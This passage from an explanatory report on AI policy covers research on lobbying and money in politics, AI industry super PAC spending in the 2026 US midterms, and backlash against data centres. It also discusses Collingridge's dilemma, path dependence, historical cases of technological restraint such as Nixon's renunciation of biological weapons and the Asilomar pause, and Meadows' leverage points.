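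A newer criticism concerns a method Gilens used in earlier work, which was to look only at proposals where rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this creates *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. Four invented proposals show how:

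| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The rich favour proposals A and B more than the poor do, and the poor favour C and D more than the rich do. Within each pair, the proposal with more support among the poor is more likely to pass. But across all four, support among the poor seems to make no difference, because the average chance of passing is 30 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor support a proposal.

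Enns is right that a flat line like this doesn't prove officials ignore the poor, but it doesn't prove they listen either, because officials who followed only the rich could produce the numbers in the table. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't show which income group officials follow. When he looks at the public as a whole, he finds that policy reflects its preferences, even after allowing for interest groups.

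The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”* (2026), pointing out that in Enns's own analysis, proposals are more likely to become law when affluent people like them more than other people do. To Gelman, that sounds like an advantage for the affluent. Enns doubts that it is, partly because the pattern also holds for proposals that most affluent people oppose. The claim that average citizens have no influence now looks too strong, but none of these studies measures the influence of billionaires, who pay for much of the campaigning about AI.

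### Why spending often seems to achieve nothing

Lobbying is easier to study one issue at a time. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues chosen at random from those that lobbyists were working on in Washington. The issues involved 214 opposing sides and 2,221 important participants, 40 per cent of whom were government officials, according to slides by Baumgartner (2008). According to the publisher's summary at Chicago Reference, 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

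One of the failures was a campaign against a 3 per cent federal tax on phone services. Telephone companies hated the tax, and members of Congress who repealed it could take credit for saving consumers money. *Does Money Buy Power* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes it as a proposal that seemed to have everything in its favour but did not pass.

Money can affect whether a bill passes even when a comparison of outcomes suggests that it doesn't. Suppose a company dislikes two bills. The first has a 10 per cent chance of passing, so the company ignores it. The second has an 80 per cent chance, and the company spends $5 million to reduce that to 50 per cent. A researcher who compares the two will find that the bill the company spent money against was five times as likely to pass, even though the spending cut its chances by 30 percentage points. Spending can also seem to have no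 effect when two equally rich sides cancel each other out, though either would lose ground if it stopped.

Earlier victories are even harder to see. A company that got a favourable rule ten years ago needs only to defend it, which is easier because American government has many points where a change can be blocked. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) uses this advantage to reconcile the two big studies. A few established top groups tend to get the policies they want, while total spending on opposing sides of an issue mostly cancels out.

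Money can also affect which issues come up. Baumgartner and colleagues drew their sample from issues with active lobbyists, so it excluded any problem that nobody could afford to lobby about. According to a Cato Institute review, they believe that money assures a group a place in policy debates in Washington, even if it doesn't bring victory, and that the issues of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda. Gilens and Page started from survey questions, so their list is broader, but their data don't distinguish a proposal that Congress rejected from one it never considered. As with the complaints in Springdale, a claim that money kept a question about AI off the agenda needs evidence that somebody wanted to raise it.

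Lobbyists also concentrate on a few issues. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (2001), Baumgartner and Leech found that the busiest 5 per cent of issues accounted for more than 45 per cent of the lobbying, and the quietest half for less than 3 per cent. If 1,000 lobbyists were spread over 100 issues this way, each of the top five would attract about 90, and each of the bottom 50 fewer than one on average. A safety group that lobbies on pre-emption joins many others, but it might be the only group to oppose a company's lawyer on how a regulator defines a reportable incident.

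### A meeting is not a vote

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide at random who gets lobbied or which offices hear about a donation. In Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a political organisation tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and local members of the organisation who had donated to campaigns. A randomly chosen group of offices learned that the members were donors, while the rest heard only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

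This is good evidence that donations help people get access, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their vote. Suppose a constituent has a 5 per cent chance of a senior meeting and a donor has a 20 per cent chance. If one such meeting in 50 changes a vote, being a donor raises the chance of changing a vote by only 0.3 percentage points (15 points × 2 per cent). Even then, the law changes only if that vote decides the outcome. A company is much more likely to change a decision if it gets a hundred meetings a year, or a single meeting with the official drafting a rule.

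Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures for *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed the positions legislators took in public. Expertise had an effect when a legislative staff member supplied it, which fits Zelizer's earlier finding about briefings from inside a caucus. Legislators seem to discount what a lobbyist tells them because they know who is paying the lobbyist.

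Three lobbyists are a small sample, and the experiments tested the effect of expertise, not of money or the threat of a well-funded opponent. They also provide little evidence about lobbying over a bill's details. A lobbyist's visit may not change a legislator's vote on a bill, but it may persuade the legislator to accept an amendment that raises a revenue threshold. Nvidia similarly concentrated on the terms of its export licences.

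Legislators can change their votes when they learn what their constituents think. Before a special session in New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and gave randomly chosen legislators the results for their own districts. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), they report that these legislators were more likely to vote as their districts wanted. A local poll may therefore be a better use of a campaign's money than another expert briefing, at least when legislators don't already know what voters think.

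### Regulatory capture in AI policy

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator or policy comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how this could happen in the United States. The experts worried most about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They most often mentioned these channels:

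- **Agenda-setting** (15 of the 17 interviews), or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss.
- **Advocacy** (13), which includes ordinary lobbying.
- **Academic capture** (10), where researchers depend on companies for money, data or computing power.
- **Information management** (9), or controlling what officials learn about a company's products.
- **Status** (7), where officials defer to companies they admire.
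- **Media capture** (7), or influence over how journalists cover AI.

The numbers measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changes policy. Experts may also mention agenda-setting more than information management because it is easier to see. Anyone can read a blueprint for regulation that a company publishes, but outsiders may never learn about a test result that it kept to itself.

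Most of these channels, including grants to universities and chief executives' dinners with senators, don't appear in lobbying disclosures. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta, which also lobbies on subjects such as privacy and children's safety, reported about $24 million.

It is also hard to tell when influence becomes capture. California's legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53 after companies objected, which could be capture or a sensible response to a badly designed requirement. Anthropic supported the final law and other companies fought it, so the industry had no single position for the state to adopt. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, and more transparency about companies' contacts with officials. An agency with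 its own experts could better judge whether a company's technical objection is real or merely convenient.

### $117 million for two sides

Two networks of political committees spent heavily to influence AI policy in the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, while Public First wants stricter oversight. Most of the money went through *super PACs*, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before two of Leading the Future's races had final results.

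| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

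Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning anyway, about 38 would have won without its help. Several of its candidates in close races lost, including Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who each received more than $500,000, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, despite $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee.

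Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First, which supported him, outspent Leading the Future, the industry group that attacked him, by almost two to one. People often cite his loss as proof of the industry's power, but one race isn't enough to tell whether the attacks were far more effective than the support or the money mattered less than both sides had hoped.

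The two networks spent mostly on primaries, where voters choose a party's candidate and often know little about the people running. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept analysis, which found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. This makes sense if television advertisements are most persuasive when voters can't simply follow their party.

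A super PAC can also influence politicians it spends nothing on. A legislator who saw $8 million of attacks on Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and the election results would not show it. But the attacks also hurt Leading the Future. They mobilised its opponents, and Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor, and he later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

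Public First helped Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, win seats in the House. They may do more for AI safety by drafting bills and sharing their expertise than by casting two of the 435 votes. Leading the Future still has the easier task, because it mostly needs to stop legislation, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually do that.

### Worry about AI and anger about data centres

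Americans are worried about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But politicians can safely ignore these opinions if they don't change how people vote.

Suppose 80 per cent of voters want a safety law, but only one in 200 of them would switch from a candidate who opposes it to her rival. She loses 0.4 percentage points and her rival gains 0.4, so the margin moves by 0.8 points. If 65 per cent of voters oppose a data centre she supports and one in 25 of them would switch, the margin moves by 5.2 points. That is more than six times as much, even though fewer voters oppose the data centre than want the law, because the data centre's opponents care more about the issue.

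Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, is an example of strong public opinion. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65 per cent of Americans, and 52 per cent of Republicans, opposed building them in their communities. When asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent higher utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

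Voters acted on these views when they could do so directly. Only one of November's local ballot measures to restrict data centres failed, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Public opinion also changed what the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, promised before the election. He had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", but he announced a halt to new data-centre permits. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed the halt as "in name only", and that she beat him.

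It is less clear that data centres decided elections between candidates. In the exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres an important factor, but fewer than half of those thought the issue crucial, and voters can say this to a pollster without letting the issue decide their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Voters in a Marquette poll in Wisconsin were also strongly opposed, but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

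The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. This could mean that the issue won Democrats votes, or that people turned against data centres because they liked the Democrats campaigning against them. The two explanations are hard to separate in a year when Democrats gained almost everywhere.

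Frontier AI safety is a weaker voting issue than data centres. People who live near a data centre can see it and expect it to affect their electricity bills, and a town council or a ballot measure can stop it before construction begins. Voters can't see a training run, and those who are worried about one have no local official to complain to. AI safety could become a stronger issue after an accident that hurt people directly, or if candidates connected it to something voters already cared about, such as their jobs or their children.

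Politicians who respond to the anger over data centres may do little about dangerous models. A ban in one Ohio town can move the project to another state, where the company trains the same model under the same safety framework. Safety groups would need to offer newly elected opponents of data centres a separate proposal, such as outside audits or incident reporting, and persuade them that it addresses a worry their voters share.

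## When a decision can still be changed

A town council can stop a data centre cheaply before construction begins, but nobody yet knows for certain how it will affect local electricity bills. By the time residents find out, five years later, the building has cost billions of dollars and companies depend on it.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology and society, described the problem known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, control has become "costly and slow".

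*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Today the harm is obvious, but whole suburbs and industries depend on cars.

The two halves of the dilemma are connected because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, many effects of a technology become visible only after companies have put it into products and sold them widely, which also makes it expensive to change. A policy window doesn't solve this, because the disaster that opens one often happens when people already rely on the technology.

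### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge looked for ways to make later changes cheaper because he didn't expect better forecasting to help much. He called a decision *corrigible* if people can quickly discover that it was a mistake, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can reverse the decision at low cost.

In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He preferred systems made of many small units, which people can add or abandon one at a time.

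Flexibility usually costs more if everything goes to plan. Suppose a government expects to need ten units of new electricity capacity over ten years. It can order one large power station now for $10 billion, or one small station a year for $1.2 billion each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $12 billion, which is $2 billion more than the large one. If demand stops growing after three years, the government can stop after spending $3.6 billion, which is $6.4 billion less than the large one. The small stations have the lower expected cost if the chance of demand stopping early in this way is above 2 ÷ (2 + 6.4), or about 24 per cent.

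Croy's main objection is that Collingridge can't supply that probability. If nobody could foresee air pollution in 1908, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it, or how much to spend on keeping cars easy to change. The mistakes might also be trivial, and some goals, such as a cure for AIDS, are urgent enough to justify a less flexible approach. Croy thinks people can usually predict something. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the petrol car in 1908. He recommends that developers pursue some correctable options, without insisting that every option be correctable.

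Croy is right that a government needs some forecast to justify paying for flexibility, but a rough one may be enough. The government in the example doesn't need to know whether the chance of a mistake is 40 or 70 per cent, because the small stations are the better choice in both cases. It also knows what each station costs to build, even if it knows little about future demand. Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows how expensive a correction will be.

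A bigger weakness of Collingridge's remedy is that it depends on somebody admitting the mistake. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead, and the limit for safe exposure based on his findings was wrong. Collingridge knew that a few experts could dominate a field in this way, and he wanted people who were usually left out to take part in decisions. But Genus and Stirling point out that he didn't say who should count as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence companies and officials with much more power.

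### One extra ball

A technology often becomes harder to change because its early success attracts more users. More drivers mean more petrol stations, which make cars more useful and bring in more drivers. This is an example of *path dependence*, in which early steps make later change harder.

The simplest model of it is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour, then repeats this many times. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

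If the urn holds *n* balls and *r* of them are red, red's expected share after the next draw is

(r ÷ n) × (r + 1) ÷ (n + 1) + (1 − r ÷ n) × r ÷ (n + 1) = r ÷ n

so the expected share always equals the current share. With one ball of each colour, red's expected final share is 1/2, although the actual share could settle anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. One extra red ball at the start raises the expected share to 2/3. If someone adds it when the urn already holds 50 of each colour, the expected share rises only to 51/101, or 50.5 per cent. At that point it would take 50 extra red balls to raise it to 2/3.

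The urn can also represent the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose one colour is the safer technology, and someone choosing a ball at the start has a 60 per cent chance of picking it. The safer colour's expected share is then 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, or 53.3 per cent, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. Someone who waits until there are 50 balls of each colour, and then knows for certain which is safer, adds only half a point. In this model it is worth acting early even on weak evidence, though there is a 40 per cent chance of making things worse. Someone with no idea which colour is safer gains nothing on average by acting early.

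### Keyboards, electric cars and neural networks

Real technologies differ from the balls in an urn because some are better than others, and buyers compare them. Companies also pay customers to switch, and engineers build adapters that let rival systems work together. A new technology can also replace both rivals.

The best-known dispute about how much this matters concerns the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the 1870s layout survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought machines to suit them. August Dvorak had patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days.

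The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A government test in 1956 found no good reason to retrain typists. They also argued that if retraining paid for itself in days, large employers would have done it.

A technology can be hard to replace without being worse than the alternatives. People clearly kept the QWERTY keyboard layout partly because they already knew it, but there is little good evidence that the world lost much as a result.

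The same disagreement arises over more important technologies. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses several in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He writes that electric cars were as popular as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, but declined as petrol cars came to seem more masculine and better for touring. He also suggests that early funding for symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks by decades.

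Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in 2025 that people probably exaggerate many such claims. He thinks some technologies were simply more practical than their rivals. He also thinks neural networks could not succeed until computing was cheap enough, and that somebody was then likely to make them work. If he is right, more money for neural networks in 1970 might have brought them forward by only a few years. This can't be tested, but falling computing costs are a strong reason to doubt that funding decisions alone caused the delay.

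### Three technologies that people held back

*Technological restraint* means deciding not to develop a technology, or at least not to use it, for an indefinite period. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the research organisation AI Impacts looked for cases in which people resisted a strong temptation to develop or use a technology. The estimates in this table come from that work and are very rough. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

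| Technology | Who held it back | Estimated value given up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Voters, legislators and regulators in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023; Italy rejected nuclear power in 1987, but its government proposed bringing it back in 2025 |
| Solar geoengineering | Climate scientists and environmental groups | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | A taboo on research weakened after 2006, but opposition to experiments continued |
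| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | Ethics boards and drug companies | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Until 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines |

These sums are enormous, but the people who said no would have received little of them. A member of an ethics board who turns down a trial loses nothing personally and, like a drug regulator, has more to fear from visible harm than from delay. Drug companies might not have earned much more from an earlier vaccine either, because demand for it wasn't changing quickly. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies this uncertainty about who would have gained as the biggest reason to doubt its cases. The cases show that institutions can block technologies of great value to society, but not that a company would give up one that was very valuable to the company itself.

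Restraint can be path-dependent too. When countries built fewer nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive and governments had less reason to want it. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether geoengineering is safe, but opponents object to those experiments because nobody has shown that it is.

Informal restraint can also weaken quickly. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the taboo on geoengineering research, and says the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years. A norm that depends on a small scientific community can change when one respected member stops following it, whereas changing Italy's nuclear policy requires the government and parliament to act.

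### Nixon gives up a working weapon

The American decision to give up biological weapons is a better test because the weapons already worked. By the late 1960s, both the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years.

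In 1969 memos, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of U.S. chemical and biological weapons, and national security adviser Henry Kissinger recommended a full study to President Nixon. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* lists both memos. Nixon said in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that there had been no such review in more than 15 years. He announced his decision on 25 November, a week after a National Security Council meeting.

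The order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, banned all biological warfare, including the use of germs that only make people ill. It limited the programme to defensive research but let scientists study offensive methods where they needed to know what to defend against. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the government destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

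Nixon gave up fairly little by renouncing biological weapons. He still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. They were also cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from making them. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) describes international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes, so moral concern alone doesn't explain the decision. Even so, Nixon acted before any treaty required the Soviet Union to do the same, whereas Truman had approved work on the hydrogen bomb after asking whether the Soviets could build one.

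Nixon's decision also shows that an old technology isn't always hard to stop. The programme had been running for 25 years, but a president could end it with one order because it had one owner and no customers, and no civilian industry depended on it. The number of people who rely on a technology may be a better guide than its age to how hard it will be to change.

As far as anyone knows, the United States has not resumed the programme, but the exception for defensive research has caused disputes. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, and that officials had disagreed about whether this was legal.

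In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme only in 1992. The treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed it.

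American restraint therefore lasted while the Soviet Union cheated. It lasted partly because Washington didn't know how large the Soviet programme was, and partly because it had another way to deter an attack. An AI company that stopped work on its main product would have no such substitute if a rival secretly continued.

### The biologists' pause

In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked other scientists to stop certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that someone might accidentally make bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California recommended extending the pause for a while and matching safety measures to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used many of their ideas in its June 1976 guidelines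 for the research it funded.

Asilomar, often described as a triumph of scientists governing themselves, was only part of the process, as Aidinoff and Kaiser show in *We’ve Been Here Before*. On the evening the NIH guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city council passed stricter rules than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the rules didn't drive the research away.

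The scientists who chose to pause delayed their own experiments, but each lost less because their competitors were waiting too, and they always meant to resume. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore weak evidence that scientists will give up a technology for good, but better evidence for Collingridge's remedy, because the biologists delayed the experiments they considered most dangerous until they had some safeguards, and regulators could easily loosen the rules later.

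An earlier attempt at restraint failed. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked physicists to stop publishing their nuclear fission results, but some refused and he could not make them comply. When the attempt led to fewer fission papers in the main American journal, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues took this as confirmation of fission's military importance and pressed their government harder to act. The biologists, by contrast, announced their pause openly, and the NIH could later withhold money from anyone it funded who ignored the guidelines.

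### Inventions that leave few records

A few famous cases can't show how often people decline a powerful technology, but Maas thinks it happens more than most people realise. He writes that governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Historians may overlook such cases because an abandoned design can leave much less of a record than a weapon that was built.

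This selection problem could be large. Suppose institutions build 70 of 100 proposed powerful technologies and abandon the other 30. If records survive for 63 of those built but only six of those abandoned, a historian will conclude that institutions abandon about 9 per cent of such technologies, when the real figure is 30 per cent.

The usual objection is that many abandoned technologies were bad ideas. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and a 10-gigaton bomb had no obvious target. If 20 of the 30 abandoned technologies in the example would never have been useful, institutions resisted a real temptation in only 10 of the remaining 80 cases, or one in eight. This is still more than one would estimate from the surviving records, but far less than 30 per cent.

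Maas replies that people too easily assume an abandoned technology could never have worked. That assumption rules out restraint by definition, because every refusal is taken as proof that the technology wasn't worth having. But his own method also has a weakness, because he looked for examples of restraint and found many, without counting the tempting technologies that people built over the same period. His list shows that restraint happens and can have many causes, but not how often it happens.

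The most convincing cases are those where the technology demonstrably worked before someone gave it up, such as the American germ weapons and the six nuclear weapons that South Africa built and then dismantled around 1990. In both cases the government had come to think it didn't need the weapons, so these cases offer less hope that a government will give up something it still badly wants.

Maas also lists features that made past restraint easier and that AI lacks or has less of. Some abandoned projects would have taken many years to produce anything useful, whereas AI companies can sell each new model. Other projects belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, whereas AI now has many owners. Others faced strong public dislike. AI faced less of it when Maas wrote in 2022, but public opinion has since become less friendly.

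AI Impacts adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction fairly early, but may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. Partial restraint may also be less useful for AI, because a single system might be enough to cause a global disaster, whereas halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste.

### What competition allows

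*Technological determinism* is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society whatever people want. Its critics, the social constructivists, study how people designed things such as bicycles and aircraft. They find arguments, dead ends and choices that could have gone another way. They also worry that calling a technology inevitable gives companies an excuse for building it.

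Dafoe takes a middle position. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he observes that researchers who study individual decisions tend to see human choice, while those who study centuries tend to see trends that nobody controls. He compares them to scientists who study waves, some of whom see the wind making ripples while others notice that the sea rises and falls with the Moon. Both groups can be right because they study different scales.

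He attributes the long-term trends to military and economic competition. A group can ignore a useful technology until a rival adopts it and gains an advantage. The group then eventually has to adopt it too or lose resources to that rival.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. They brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to work, and he says Japan eventually lost the technology. Historians have questioned how completely it gave up guns, but it did fall far behind Western countries in weapons. The policy lasted more than two centuries, partly because Japan is an island and was hard to invade. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand trade. Within 15 years the old government had fallen, and its successors rushed to adopt Western industry and weapons.

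This theory is more useful than a general claim that technology is or isn't inevitable, because we can use it to ask how soon a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But like Kingdon's account of policy windows, it can fit almost any outcome afterwards unless someone measured the competition beforehand. The American germ weapons are a difficult case for this reason. The Soviet Union was a powerful rival and kept its programme, yet it never forced the United States to restart its own. Dafoe could answer that germ weapons gave Moscow little advantage, but that is easier to say now than in 1969. The AI pauses of 2026 were too short to test the theory, because a rival could gain little from them.

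Dafoe also discusses *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. He thinks the idea is important but often hard to apply. Someone has to find two paths that would both work, which is knowledge companies would pay well for, and then predict where each will lead, which hardly anyone can do.

His clearest example avoids most of this difficulty. Engineers could have invented the seat belt before the car without predicting whether petrol or electric cars would win, since any fast vehicle would need a way to hold passengers in place during a crash. Similarly, a reliable way to stop an AI training run quickly would be useful whichever company or design comes out ahead.

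## How to compare leverage points

A quick way to stop an AI training run, a clause in an audit law, and a new director on a company's board might each make AI safer, but someone with one year and a small budget can't work on all of them. These options are hard to compare because they affect different decisions at different costs, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### Twelve places to intervene

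One approach is to rank kinds of change by how powerful they usually are. In *Leverage Points* (1999), Meadows lists twelve places to intervene in a system, such as a company, a city or an economy. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and keeps her numbering, but the technology policy examples are not hers.

| Rank | Place to intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes and limits | Raising the maximum fine for breaking a safety law |
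| 11 | Size of reserves | Keeping spare inspectors for emergencies |
| 10 | Physical structure | Choosing where to build chip factories |
| 9 | Length of delays | Stopping a training run sooner after someone gives the order |
| 8 | Feedback that corrects problems | Suspending a product automatically when it fails a test |
| 7 | Feedback that speeds up growth | Slowing the use of AI to build better AI |
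| 6 | Flow of information | Sending an evaluator's full findings to the board |
| 5 | Rules | Requiring companies to show that a model is safe before release |
| 4 | Power to change the system's structure | Letting a regulator redefine "frontier model" without a new law |
| 3 | Goals | Taking the promotion of nuclear power away from the body that regulates its safety, as Congress did in 1974 |
| 2 | Paradigm, or shared beliefs behind the system | Doubting that every powerful technology is inevitable |
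| 1 | Ability to step outside any paradigm | Treating every theory of how AI will develop as possibly wrong |

Meadows put numbers last because a new tax rate or limit usually leaves people with the same goals, information and incentives. She thought policymakers still gave numbers nearly all their attention. She ranked information higher, citing, among other examples, a 1986 law that made American factories publish their emissions of toxic chemicals. The law set no new limits, but reported emissions fell by about 40 per cent within a few years. Some of that fall may have had other causes, or come from changes in what factories reported.

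The ranking is based on experience rather than measurement. Meadows first wrote a version of it on a flip chart, in frustration, at a meeting about world trade. She drew on decades of work by systems analysts, but she called the order tentative and said that every item had exceptions. A number, for example, can matter a great deal if changing it triggers something higher on the list. Raising the threshold in a safety law from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations changes only a number, but it could exempt most developers from the law's rules.

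She also warned that people resist changes most strongly near the top of the list. The ranking is therefore a better guide to how much a change would do than to how much it would do for a given effort. Suppose a year's work on a reporting rule worth 10 units has a 20 per cent chance of success, while a year's work on changing a country's beliefs about technology, which would be worth 1,000 units, has a 0.1 per cent chance. The expected gain is 2 units for the rule and 1 unit for the beliefs.

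People often find a leverage point but push it the wrong way. Meadows took this warning from her teacher Jay Forrester, a pioneer of computer models of cities and economies. In his model of the world's problems, economic growth was a leverage point. Political leaders were trying to speed growth up, but he thought they should often slow it down. Many economists rejected his model, but the warning doesn't depend on it. For example, a government worried about dangerous AI might fund its own country's companies to keep them ahead of foreign ones. The speed of development is probably a leverage point, but the funding could increase the danger if foreign companies then speed up too.

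### A specific plan or a whole institution

Another solution is to estimate effects in numbers. The Effective Institutions Project, a group that tries to improve the decisions of powerful organisations, published two models for this in 2021. The *specific-strategy* model is for someone who already has an institution and a plan in mind. It has three parts:

- **Opportunity** is the benefit if the plan succeeds, how long that benefit will last, and how much this person's involvement raises the chance of success.
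- **Risk** is the harm their involvement might do, as opposed to the chance that it simply fails.
- **Cost** is the extra money and staff time they would spend, not the cost of the whole campaign.

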